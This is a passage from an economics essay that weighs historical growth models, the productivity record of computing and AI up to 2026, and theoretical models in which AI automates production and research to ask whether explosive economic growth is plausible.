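The equation gives growth of more than 7 percent for 2019, about twice the actual rate. With *B* at 0.55 and growth at 7 percent, the explosion is about 25 years away. If we start from the actual growth of the 2010s instead, it is about 50 years away, around 2070, even if acceleration resumes at once.

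One slow decade would be weak evidence against Roodman's model. At the economy's present size, the fitted shocks have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points in a single year, so the 2010s fall well within the model's range. But actual world growth varies far less than that from year to year, which suggests that the equation describes the modern economy badly.

### Garfinkel's objections

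Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, doubts that the long acceleration happened. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* he finds most of the evidence for growth before modern times extremely unreliable. For example, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman takes his figures for that period from the same standard atlas that Kremer used, so the objection applies to him too. In the newer archaeological data Garfinkel examined, the best-grounded series fit continuous acceleration slightly worse than the alternative.

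That alternative is a single speed-up in the centuries around the industrial revolution. Garfinkel points out that farming economies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals, and that organised research contributed almost nothing to their growth. It would not be surprising if they grew at a different rate for reasons unrelated to their size. Growth rates also differ enormously between countries today for reasons such as bad government, and some countries have grown rapidly once an obstacle disappeared.

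In the online discussion of the paper, Roodman replies that almost nobody in this debate specifies how the errors around a curve should behave. Without that, any curve can be said to fit, because any gap between the curve and the data can be called error. An S-curve that flattens in 1950 could "fit" world population, but every later error would have the same sign, which a proper test would detect. He also objects that Garfinkel mostly tests whether *B* equals 1, when any value above 0 produces an explosion. Garfinkel's estimate from the population figures up to 1700 put *B* between about -0.2 and 0.5. That range includes both constant growth and considerable acceleration, so the early data cannot settle whether growth was accelerating.

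Roodman is right to ask for explicit tests, but his model fails one of them. His main test rejects constant growth over the whole of history, but Garfinkel does not defend that view, and the test does not rule out a single speed-up. Roodman concedes much of this and puts significant weight on the possibility that growth accelerated in episodes that are now over.

Errors in the ancient data have little effect on the predicted date of explosion. When Roodman divided or multiplied the earliest output figures by 2.7, with smaller adjustments to later ones, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. The early data matter more for judging whether growth is likely to accelerate again. Both sides agree that growth sped up after 1500, but if it had also been speeding up for thousands of years before that, we would have more reason to expect it to do so again. One reply to Garfinkel is that continuous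 acceleration is the simpler hypothesis and fits the data after 1500, which are more reliable. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting several centuries would look much the same, and it is hard to choose between the two hypotheses on the evidence after 1500 alone.

### Vinding's case that growth has peaked

The writer Magnus Vinding gives the slowdown much more weight. He writes in *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* that world growth fell from above 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s, while the economy doubled about three times. He argues that growth had always sped up over three doublings before, so the decline is unprecedented and may mean that the era of rising growth rates is over. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, he adds that Roodman's model fits worse and worse as the decades pass.

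The slowdown is significant when history is measured in doublings of the economy rather than years. Sixty years is a tiny part of 12,000, but the economy has doubled only about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, so the slowdown covers a fifth of the growth that the model has to explain. Anyone who counts in doublings to argue that a new growth mode is likely has to measure the slowdown the same way.

The claim that the slowdown is unprecedented is weaker. In Roodman's data, output grew by about 0.04 percent a year in the first millennium CE, compared with 0.07 percent between 3000 and 2000 BCE, more than three doublings earlier. That slowdown ended after a thousand years. Garfinkel distrusts figures of this kind, but Vinding's claim about all of economic history relies on similar ones. The recent decline is also less steady than Vinding describes. Growth in Roodman's data bottomed out in the 1980s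 and 1990s and then recovered a little. These data adjust for purchasing power, which gives poorer, fast-growing countries more weight than market exchange rates would.

Vinding also argues from physical limits. The physicist Tom Murphy calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, solar panels would have to cover all the land on Earth within 350 years. Growth must therefore fall close to zero fairly soon by historical standards, and its peak must be near the present. But we can't tell from this whether the peak has passed, and if growth continued at today's rates, none of these limits would stop it within a century. Vinding says only that there is a non-trivial chance the peak is past, and he allows that the decline may be temporary.

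### Falling birth rates

A simpler explanation for the slowdown is that people stopped having more children as their incomes rose. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. In Roodman's data, GWP growth was about 1.5 percentage points lower in the 2010s than in the 1960s, and slower population growth directly accounts for a little over half of that drop.

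The larger effect is on ideas. In the idea-production equation, growth accelerates only if the number of researchers grows faster and faster. That was possible only while more output led to more people. Davidson uses this to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of income per person in the richest countries over the past 150 years. Total world output kept accelerating for longer because population growth in poorer countries was still rising. Slate Star Codex's *1960* dates the end of this acceleration to 1960.

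American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, but income per person kept growing at a roughly constant rate. Roodman takes this as a reason to doubt that population growth explains steady growth. The usual answer, which seems adequate, is that ideas cross borders and that a rising share of people went into research, as in Jones's account of American growth.

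Still, falling birth rates explain the break in the trend better than the competing interpretations do. Roodman's equation leaves them out, since it assumes that a larger economy always grows faster. Vinding's projection extends the slowdown without requiring any particular cause, so it can't be used to predict what would reverse it. If growth stopped accelerating because extra output no longer led to more people, AI that could do research might restore the acceleration, because an economy could then turn extra output into extra researchers by building more machines.

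### The next hundred years

If Roodman's equation held, annual growth would probably pass 30 percent before 2050, and over the next century the economy would either grow beyond comparison with today's or collapse. Garfinkel sees no particular reason in the historical record to expect another acceleration, though the record does not rule one out. Vinding expects growth to keep declining. If it fell evenly from 3 percent to 1 percent over the century, output would rise about sevenfold, compared with 19-fold at a steady 3 percent.

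If the birth-rate explanation is right, growth will slow as population levels off unless something can substitute for human researchers. Center for Global Development's *Ultimate Resource Peaking* likewise predicts that gains in living standards will eventually shrink as the supply of potential innovators does. Acceleration could resume with a good enough substitute, and the decades since 1960 would be poor evidence against this because no such substitute existed then.

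Vinding disputes that last step. Computers have been far better than people at some kinds of mental work since about 1950, and scientists and engineers have used them more and more, yet growth fell. The dispute depends on whether computers have so far replaced researchers or only given them better tools, and the growth record since 1970 offers some evidence on this. That makes it more concrete than the disagreements Fisher and Severini (2025) describe in *Predicting Long-Term Technological Change*. They argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mainly philosophical ones about the history and future of technology.

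## Computers since 1970 and AI since 2022 compared with measured growth

Computing is the closest precedent for AI because computers also took over mental work, improved enormously within one lifetime and spread to nearly every workplace. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. That increase is about 27 doublings, while fifty years of growth at 2 percent raises income per person about 2.7-fold, or less than one and a half doublings.

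The American record supports Hanson's point that great inventions can leave the growth rate unchanged. Jones (2025), in his Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco talk *AI and Economic Growth*, notes that income per person stayed close to its 2 percent growth trend through electricity, antibiotics, the internet and the smartphone. How much this supports ordinary growth as the default forecast for AI depends on why computers changed the growth rate so little.

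### Why computing did not raise the growth rate

One reason computing has not raised growth more is that people spend little of their income on it. An input adds to growth roughly its share of income multiplied by its own growth rate. Jones reports that payments for computers rose from about 2.5 to 3.1 percent of American GDP in the 1990s and have since fallen to about 2 percent, because prices dropped faster than quantities rose. If the amount of computing in use grew by 30 percent a year at a share of 2.5 percent, it would add 0.75 percentage points to annual growth. That is far from explosive, but it is more than a third of a 2 percent growth rate, so the small share can't explain why growth did not rise at all.

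Firms also need decades to reorganise around a new technology. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power raised productivity noticeably only after 1830, according to the IMF (2025), partly because the industries that used steam were still a small part of the economy. Factories later had to redesign their production lines for electricity, and offices had to change their administration for computers. Slow reorganisation can explain why the productivity boom from computers didn't begin until the mid-1990s, but not why it ended a decade later.

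Other sources of growth may have been fading while computing spread. Jones suggests that the great inventions of the past 150 years may have kept growth from slowing. Ideas get harder to find, so an economy with only steam or only electricity would soon have slowed. If so, AI could be the next invention that keeps growth at 2 percent for another few decades.

This explanation is hard to test because nobody can observe the past fifty years without computers, but it fits the arithmetic. If computing added about half a percentage point a year and total growth did not rise, everything else must have added less than before. Jones has spent much of his career studying the 2 percent trend and admits he is biased towards expecting it to continue. Even so, he calls its continuation the worst case and expects AI to change the economy profoundly over 25 years.

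### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus asks which statistics would change if computing were about to break this pattern. He defines an economic singularity as a point after which information technology makes growth rise rapidly, and he dates it to the year growth passes 20 percent. The results here come from the paper's January 2017 revision; the journal article followed in 2021.

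His model has two inputs, labour and information capital (computers, software and the like), and all technical progress makes the capital better. Output then grows at

$$g_Y = \alpha\,(g_K + h) + (1-\alpha)\,g_L$$

where α is capital's share of income, *g*<sub>K</sub> and *g*<sub>L</sub> are the growth rates of capital and labour, and *h* is the yearly improvement in capital. Everything depends on what happens to α as capital becomes abundant:

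- If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is exactly 1, α stays constant and growth settles at a steady rate.
- If the elasticity is below 1, α shrinks towards zero. Labour limits output, and better computers eventually make no difference to growth.
- If it is above 1, α rises towards 1. Output then depends almost entirely on machines, which the economy can build in any quantity, so growth keeps accelerating.

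Nordhaus simulates an economy with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10 percent a year, and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25. Growth looks fairly normal for decades, then accelerates sharply after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 percent.

He derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) now updates three of them every month and adds other indicators.

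| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2017 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | ambiguous, close to 1 | dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | no | no break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | yes | yes, strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | no | dropped, direction unclear |
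| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | yes | yes, one measure strong and two mild |
| Productivity is surging unmeasured outside information technology | no | dropped as too hard to measure |

So two of the six tests were positive, but only weakly. Capital's share had risen by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become that dominant. Hanson's post *Failed Singularity Model* counts the other four predictions as rejected, a slight overstatement because Nordhaus called one of them ambiguous.

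Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that were getting cheaper fast, which would speed up growth without any change in production. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, consumers shifted slightly the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Later data barely change Nordhaus's date for capital's share to reach 80 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put labour's share of business output at 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That leaves about 47 percent for capital in Nordhaus's broad sense. If capital's share rose by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent in the mid-2090s.

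In July 2026, six of the Stanford lab's twelve indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The lab compares each indicator with simulations based mostly on data from 1997 to 2019, and counts any value above the 80th percentile as at least mild evidence. Two or three of the twelve would exceed that threshold by chance alone. Six did, but several of them overlap, and both strong indicators (capital's share of income, and the share of software and research in business assets) continue old trends, which the lab deliberately counts as evidence. Output, TFP and labour productivity were all neutral, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

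A weakness of these tests, and so of Nordhaus's dates, is that he extends a straight line from a few decades of data, while his own model predicts a curve. In the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant objects that the data are few and cover a short period, and that the model makes strong assumptions about how technology would change. The straight line is reasonable if computing builds up gradually, but it would miss a technology that suddenly made machines much better substitutes for people.

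### American productivity since AI became widely available

From late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, American output per hour grew by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019, according to official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). By the end of that period, output per hour was about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate. The 0.7-point increase in the growth rate matches the improvement in Syverson's scenario, which falls well short of a new growth mode even if it lasts thirty years. AI can't account for all of the faster growth, because the period starts three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

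According to Fortune (2026), Brynjolfsson estimates that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and argues that the economy is moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. His evidence includes a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, even though output kept growing at a healthy pace.

The same numbers could also reflect weak hiring rather than faster output growth. Measured productivity rises whenever output grows and hiring stalls, whatever the reason for the stall. In the boom of 1995 to 2000, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year, well above its norm of 3 percent. After the 2009 recession, productivity rose mainly because employers cut hours, and CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that recent growth looks more like that recovery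 than the 1990s boom. Official figures support this for the period as a whole, since business output grew by only 2.5 percent a year between late 2019 and mid-2026. The third quarter of 2026 looked better, with output up at an annual rate of 3.7 percent and hours almost flat. But over the year to that quarter, productivity rose by 2.1 percent, less than Brynjolfsson's figure for 2025.

### Building data centres and using AI

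AI can add to GDP before anybody uses it productively, because building data centres counts as investment. Ovide (2026) reports in *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* that some economists attribute half or more of American growth in 2025 to AI spending, while others attribute almost none to it.

Most of the disagreement is about imports. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so if a data centre costs $100 million and $60 million of that pays for imported chips and equipment, GDP rises by $40 million. Goldman Sachs economists concluded that imports cancelled out AI's whole contribution to growth in 2025. *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows*, by the investment research firm Morningstar, puts the contribution at 0.4 percentage points as officially measured. Official statistics don't report growth due to AI separately, so each estimate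 depends on how analysts treat the imported equipment.

Even the high estimates would be little evidence of a new growth mode. Investment adds to growth only while it is increasing. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and that forecasters expected about twice that in 2026. If spending then stayed at the higher level, its direct contribution to growth would be zero. The firms plainly expect AI to earn a great deal, and Wachter and Wachter argue that the firms risk bankruptcy if it doesn't, but the spending measures only their expectations.

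The gains from using AI matter more for long-run growth but are harder to find in the statistics. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that 36 percent of people used generative AI at the end of 2025, up from 30 percent a year earlier. Only about 13 percent of working-age adults used it every day. By mid-2025 it was used in 5.7 percent of all working hours, mostly for separate tasks such as drafting text or looking something up.

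If people got 25 percent more done in those hours, a figure Jones mentions for programmers, total output would be roughly 1.4 percent higher. That is a little over half a percentage point a year over the first two and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The true figure for that period was probably lower, because this rough calculation assumes that everyone gains as much as programmers and turns all the time saved into extra output. Since then, use has grown and the tools have improved.

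Adoption may even reduce output at first. In manufacturing, productivity tends to follow a J-shape after a firm adopts a new technology, according to a Federal Reserve speech in World Commerce Review's *What will AI mean for the labour market?*. Firms lose output while they retrain staff and experiment, and those that persist make larger gains later. We should therefore expect weak productivity figures soon after adoption whether the technology is useful or disappointing.

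AI itself has improved much faster than any of these measures has grown. In late 2024 Jones gave an OpenAI model a growth problem that had taken him a couple of hours at the whiteboard, and the model solved it correctly in five minutes. In February 2026 he reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed every human on the company's two-hour coding exam. Stronger models have followed. Progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, and AI has done less well on open-ended work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan 2026) reports that in 2026 expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

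### How much a few years of data can show

The figures since 2022 are good evidence that AI has not yet produced anything like explosive growth. Anyone who expected it to do so within three or four years of ChatGPT was wrong.

They don't establish much beyond that, partly because the figures are still being revised. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth since late 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, largely because it had overestimated hours worked. Ordinary year-to-year variation is larger than that revision. If annual productivity growth typically differs from its trend by 1.5 points, a four-year average has a standard error of 0.75 points, about as large as the improvement from 1.5 to 2.2 percent.

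*Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) argues that electrification, automation, computers and the internet all made capital cheaper without making each dollar of it more productive. In its model, if new capital became 1 percent more productive each year, the growth rate would nearly double within about 13 years, the typical lifetime of capital. American data show no such acceleration in 75 years. If large-scale use of AI began around 2025, the data would show by the late 2030s whether AI has had this effect. The 13-year figure depends on the model, but it seems right that a lasting change should be visible within one or two decades of wide use.

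A decade of faster growth might not mean that a new growth mode has begun. By 2000, growth had been rapid for five years during a computer boom that soon ended. Slow growth might not rule one out either, since in Hanson's illustration of the next transition, growth is only 8 percent four years before it reaches 500 percent. World output has grown by only about an eighth since 2022, or a sixth of a doubling, so nearly all the growth in which a new mode might appear this century is still to come.

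### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to determine how quickly AI affects the economy. They separate the invention of new AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products. Each stage can only go so fast, and a breakthrough in methods affects the economy only after the later stages, so they expect transformative effects to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not imply a small effect. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025), published later that year, explains that it does not mean mundane or predictable either.

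In November 2026 they restated the position with Rishi Bommasani. They call advanced AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still hold that human and organisational change limits the pace more than progress in capabilities does. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether testing could become faster, perhaps through computer simulation or different regulation, which people who doubt that AI will transform medicine often don't consider.

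If institutions can remove their own obstacles, past lags are a poor guide for forecasting future ones. Competition gives some of them a reason to try, as Hanson argued against Caplan. But the computer industry had strong commercial reasons to hurry, and it still took decades to change how offices worked.

The view of AI as a normal technology also covers less than a century. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's but say they do not know what comes after it. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years, and a century has room for two such periods. Slow adoption is a strong argument against a new growth mode by 2035, but a forecast of no new mode by 2126 needs some further reason, such as tasks that AI never takes over.

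### Whether the computing precedent applies to AI

Nordhaus, whose tests came out mostly negative, also explains why AI might break the pattern. Steam, electricity and online shopping multiplied what people could do, while a sufficiently capable AI would replace human intelligence. In his aircraft example, going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite, because the number of aircraft in the air no longer depends on how many people can fly.

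The growth record suggests that computers never fully substituted for researchers. If they had done so since the 1970s, research effort would have grown in line with computing power, by about 45 percent a year. With the values given earlier for the idea-production equation, the stock of ideas would eventually have grown by more than 10 percent a year. Actual TFP growth was around 1 percent. This answers much of Vinding's objection that computers have not sped up growth, because computers did the calculations while researchers still had to choose the problem and decide what the results meant.

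Fully automating one occupation did not speed up growth either. Nordhaus recounts that "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once, were in high demand in the nineteenth century. Mechanical calculators eliminated the demand for that skill around 1900, and output per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. Bookkeeping became cheaper, but firms still needed people for all their other work.

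The precedent of computers is strong evidence about how AI affects growth when it does many tasks very well and leaves the rest to people, which fairly describes most AI use in 2026. It is much weaker evidence about AI that can do practically all tasks, because no earlier technology came close to that. The first kind of AI could develop into the second with little change in measured growth until late in the process.

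## Growth models in which AI replaces human labour

Without a historical precedent, anyone who argues that AI will start a new growth mode has to rely on economic models. Davidson set out the fullest version of that argument in 2021 and concluded that explosive growth, meaning more than 30 percent a year, is plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

Davidson's main argument extends the birth-rate explanation for the modern slowdown. He argues that growth stopped accelerating when extra output stopped leading to more people, and that AI that could do people's work would restart the acceleration. He adds that growth models designed for the steady 20th century typically predict explosive growth if economists change them to let machines replace workers. Even for someone who trusts none of these models, he argues, 120 years of steady growth are not enough reason to rule out another acceleration.

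The same theory predicts a slowdown if AI does not replace researchers. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson gives about a 75 percent probability that a growing number of researchers explains the steady growth of the recent past. Because the UN expects population growth to slow sharply this century, he calls stagnation highly plausible. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite his tentative probability of explosive growth this century as 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

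### Benjamin Jones's objections

In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones calls 30 percent growth "very unlikely". Davidson notes that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise would have a precedent. One of Jones's objections is that growth was close to zero for most of history, so the ratio depends on which ancient growth rate we pick. He argues that history reliably shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

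Davidson replies with an imagined debate between two economists in 1600. One has seen growth rise tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and won't rule out another tenfold rise to 3 percent. The other says that history supports a rise of only 0.3 points. The first economist would have been right. One success doesn't make reasoning from ratios reliable, but it is a good reason not to dismiss 30 percent growth just because the jump looks too big.

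Jones calculates that at 30 percent growth a year, income per person would rise about 700-fold in 25 years (he rounds this up to 1,000). By comparison, American income today is about 100 times the level at which people starve. He adds that the economy would have to replace its equipment almost continuously, and that the owners of the old equipment and the workers trained to use it would try to stop this.

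Davidson suggests an easier route. Average world income is about $10,000 a year, and some people spend more than $1 million. If AI let everyone consume that much, output would rise 100-fold, and doing this in 18 years would take growth of 30 percent a year. He thinks this would need little new infrastructure, which is hard to accept, because giving everybody several large houses and constant flights would require an enormous amount of building. His other example, unlimited expert advice in medicine, law and teaching, is more convincing because software can supply it.

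Jones's most telling point is that even if machines can do everything, a large rise in living standards requires new inventions. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them doesn't get anyone to work faster, and past some point they cause traffic jams. Faster commutes require somebody to invent a better way to travel. Machines that only made more of today's goods would run short of things worth making, so the strongest case for explosive growth requires machines that also do research.

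### Machines that build machines

In a simple example, an economy with a fixed number of workers produces 100 units a year with 250 units of capital. It invests a quarter of its output, or 25 units, and loses 5 percent of its capital, or 12.5 units, to wear. Capital therefore grows by 12.5 units, or 5 percent. In the production function introduced earlier, with capital's share at one third, 5 percent more capital raises output by only about 1.7 percent.

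The gain shrinks every year, because wear rises in step with capital while investment rises only in step with output. Growth stops when wear equals investment. By then capital is 2.8 times its original size, but output is only 41 percent higher. Without better technology or more workers, the economy can't grow further.

Korinek describes the age of AI as one in which labour, like capital, becomes reproducible. Output then depends only on the amount of capital, and doubling the machines doubles the output. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for Coefficient Giving, writes the resulting growth rate as

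growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − wear.

In the example, this gives growth of 0.25 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 5 percent a year, with no new workers or inventions. That is faster than today's 3 percent but well short of explosive growth. Published figures are higher because they assume more investment or more productive capital.

| Assumptions | Share invested | Output per unit of capital | Wear | Growth |
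|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 25 percent | 0.4 | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Latham-Proença's benchmark | 56 percent | 0.5 | 10 percent | 18 percent |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 20 percent | 1.5 (implied) | ignored | 30 percent |

Latham-Proença takes the 18 percent figure from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which people invest more than half of output because the return on capital is so high. He calls the figure a benchmark, not an estimate.

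Erdil and Besiroglu reach 30 percent because they expect AI workers to be cheap. They start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> computations a second. At the hardware prices they use, that much computing costs about $15,000. If software were as efficient as the brain, each $15,000 would therefore add a worker as productive as the average American. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent if

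cost per AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output invested)<sup>10/7</sup>.

With a fifth of output invested, the limit is almost exactly $15,000. Before wear on capital is subtracted, the same formula gives about 18 percent growth if an AI worker costs $30,000 and 8 percent if it costs $100,000. The $15,000 pays for computing and electricity, which may be enough for a desk job, but a machine that replaces a builder or a nurse also needs a body. At $100,000 per worker, output per unit of capital falls back to 0.4, and subtracting 5 percent for wear leaves growth of 3 percent, as now. Explosive growth by this route therefore depends on cheap robots as well as capable AI. Cheaper chips would help, but Erdil and Besiroglu leave them out of the calculation.

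Trammell and Korinek argue that because wages rise as the economy accumulates capital, a machine that can do all work will eventually be worth building at any cost, even if that cost never falls. Erdil and Besiroglu put US capital at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. If capital receives one third of income, a machine that fully replaced an average worker would already pay for itself at any price below about $850,000. If capital per worker grew by 2 percent a year for a century, that limit would rise to about $6 million.

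This is a good reason to expect full automation eventually, but a machine that only breaks even adds little to growth. At the break-even price, an extra dollar of capital yields only about 13 cents of output a year. If technology then improved by 1.25 percent a year, the example economy would be growing by only about 8 percent a year after a century. A new growth mode within a century would require the price of such machines to fall much further or technology to improve much faster.

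### Adding automated research

Better technology raises output per unit of capital, which also raises the growth rate in an economy where machines do all the work. The table continues the example in two versions. In the first, people still do the research and total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 1.25 percent a year. In the second, machines also do the research, and research effort grows in line with the capital stock. The growth of technology is then calculated from the idea-production equation, with the λ of 0.75 and β of 2.4 used earlier. Research effort starts at today's level in both versions.

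| Years after full automation | Growth with human research | Growth with automated research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 percent | 6.4 percent |
| 10 | 7.9 percent | 8.1 percent |
| 20 | 9.5 percent | 10.5 percent |
| 30 | 11 percent | 14 percent |
| 40 | 14 percent | 21 percent |
| 50 | 16 percent | 37 percent |

Automated research makes little difference in the first 20 years but a very large difference by year 50. Growth passes 30 percent after about 47 years with automated research and 88 years without it.

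The acceleration would come sooner if automation suddenly increased the amount of research. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the combined computing power of Nvidia chips in use has doubled about every ten months. In today's economy, a tenfold jump in research effort would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. In the example, however, the jump would double the stock of ideas and permanently raise capital growth from 5 to 15 percent a year.

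### When automated research is enough

AI may automate research before it can run farms and building sites. Whether growth then accelerates depends on a threshold that Trammell and Korinek derive from two relationships:

$$Y \propto A K^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto A^{-\beta}K^{\xi}$$

The left equation is the production function with the number of workers fixed. The right equation is the idea-production equation with machines doing research, where ξ measures how strongly research responds to extra machines. ξ equals λ if machines do all of the research, and is about half of λ if they do half of the research tasks.

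Capital tends to grow in line with output. When *A* doubles, *K* therefore rises by more than double, because higher output pays for more machines, which raise output again. In symbols, *K* is proportional to *A*<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>. Putting this into the right-hand equation gives

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto A^{\,\xi/(1-\alpha)\,-\,\beta}$$

If the exponent is positive, technology grows faster as it improves, and growth accelerates. The exponent is positive when ξ ÷ β is greater than 1 − α, which is about two thirds if capital's share is one third.

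The most widely used estimate of λ ÷ β for the American economy as a whole is about one third, which leaves even fully automated research well short of the two-thirds threshold. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate the ratio at about three fifths, arguing that the average ability of researchers fell as the profession grew. Firms could avoid that problem by running many copies of their best AI system. Three fifths is still just below the threshold, but the 47 percent capital share implied by the 2026 business figures lowers the threshold to 0.53, which the ratio exceeds. Erdil and Besiroglu state the condition in terms of production and find that, with a ratio of 0.32, growth accelerates once the exponent on capital exceeds 0.68. Automated research would therefore be enough if AI roughly doubled capital's share of income from one third.

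An economy below the threshold gets a temporary boost. Its long-run growth rate rises from one third to one half of the rate of population growth, which is little help if population stops growing. At constant chip prices, the economy can also afford only a limited number of virtual researchers. The United States spends a little under 2 percent of GDP on information-processing equipment, so even spending all of GDP on computers would increase the number of virtual researchers only about 50-fold. With the λ and β above, that would multiply the stock of ideas by about 3.4. But Trammell and Korinek think so much research might well produce machines that could take over production, in which case the acceleration would continue.

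### The 2026 results on automating AI research

Some fields are far above the threshold of 1. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that chips became more efficient about five times as fast as the number of chip researchers grew, a ratio of 5. They also put AI software above 1, because the computing that many AI tasks require has halved roughly every year, slightly faster than the number of AI researchers has grown. But chips and software are a small part of the economy, so their effect on overall growth depends on how much their progress helps other fields.

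*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models these spillovers. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, since better chips allow better software and better software helps to design chips. Higher output also pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other fields lead to infinite output within six years. This can happen even while machines still can't do some tasks, if automation advances fast enough.

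This result shows that an economy could pass the threshold long before AI does most jobs. The strength of the loops is much less clear. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that if better software allows more AI researchers to run on the same chips, and software improves faster than research effort grows, each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

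The past ratio could overstate the effect of automation. AI companies hired more researchers but also gave them far more computing power for experiments, and the progress due to that extra computing power would not continue if only the number of researchers rose. We can also estimate only the ratio of λ to β from historical data. Both could be near zero if experiments have to be run one after another and extra researchers hardly help, and growth would then soon reach a ceiling however many AI researchers there were. Trammell and Korinek add that AI systems may need information from the real economy, such as what people learn on the job, whose supply grows only as fast as the economy.

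On present evidence, software research may be just past the point where automation would become self-reinforcing, and research as a whole is probably below it. The required automation has not happened yet. Latham-Proença cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI research will need no humans by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. Even if that happens, the effect on GWP would depend on the spillovers, the part of the model with the least evidence.

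The threshold also affects what we should expect without AI. Davidson notes that most models of technological progress give constant growth only if a parameter has one exact value. Growth explodes if the value is slightly higher and fades if it is slightly lower. He discusses a model by the economist Pietro Peretto that avoids this because new firms appear at just the rate that keeps research per firm from rising. But the model also implies that output would become infinite if the law banned new firms, which is hard to believe. Another century of 2 percent growth is therefore a less natural default than the historical record suggests.

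### The range of outcomes

Trammell and Korinek (*Annual Review of Economics*, 2026) survey most of the models in this literature but give no probabilities.

| What machines take over | Further assumption | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | no limit from natural resources | keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite |
| Production | resources keep a fixed share of income | settles at a higher rate |
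| Research | ideas get harder to find quickly | settles at a higher rate if population grows |
| Research | ideas get harder to find slowly | accelerates towards infinity |
| Research | extra researchers soon stop helping | settles at a higher rate |
| Research | rapid progress destroys inventors' profits | unclear |
| Production and research | almost any | accelerates towards infinity |

In some growth models, a firm profits from an invention only until a rival improves on it. If AI made improvements arrive much faster, those profits would end too soon to pay for the research. Firms would then invest less in research, and growth might not rise at all.

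Automating production speeds up growth in nearly every model, but the effect of automating research alone ranges from none to explosive growth. In most of these models, labour's share of income also falls towards zero. Wages could still rise or fall, because workers might receive a tiny share of an enormous output.

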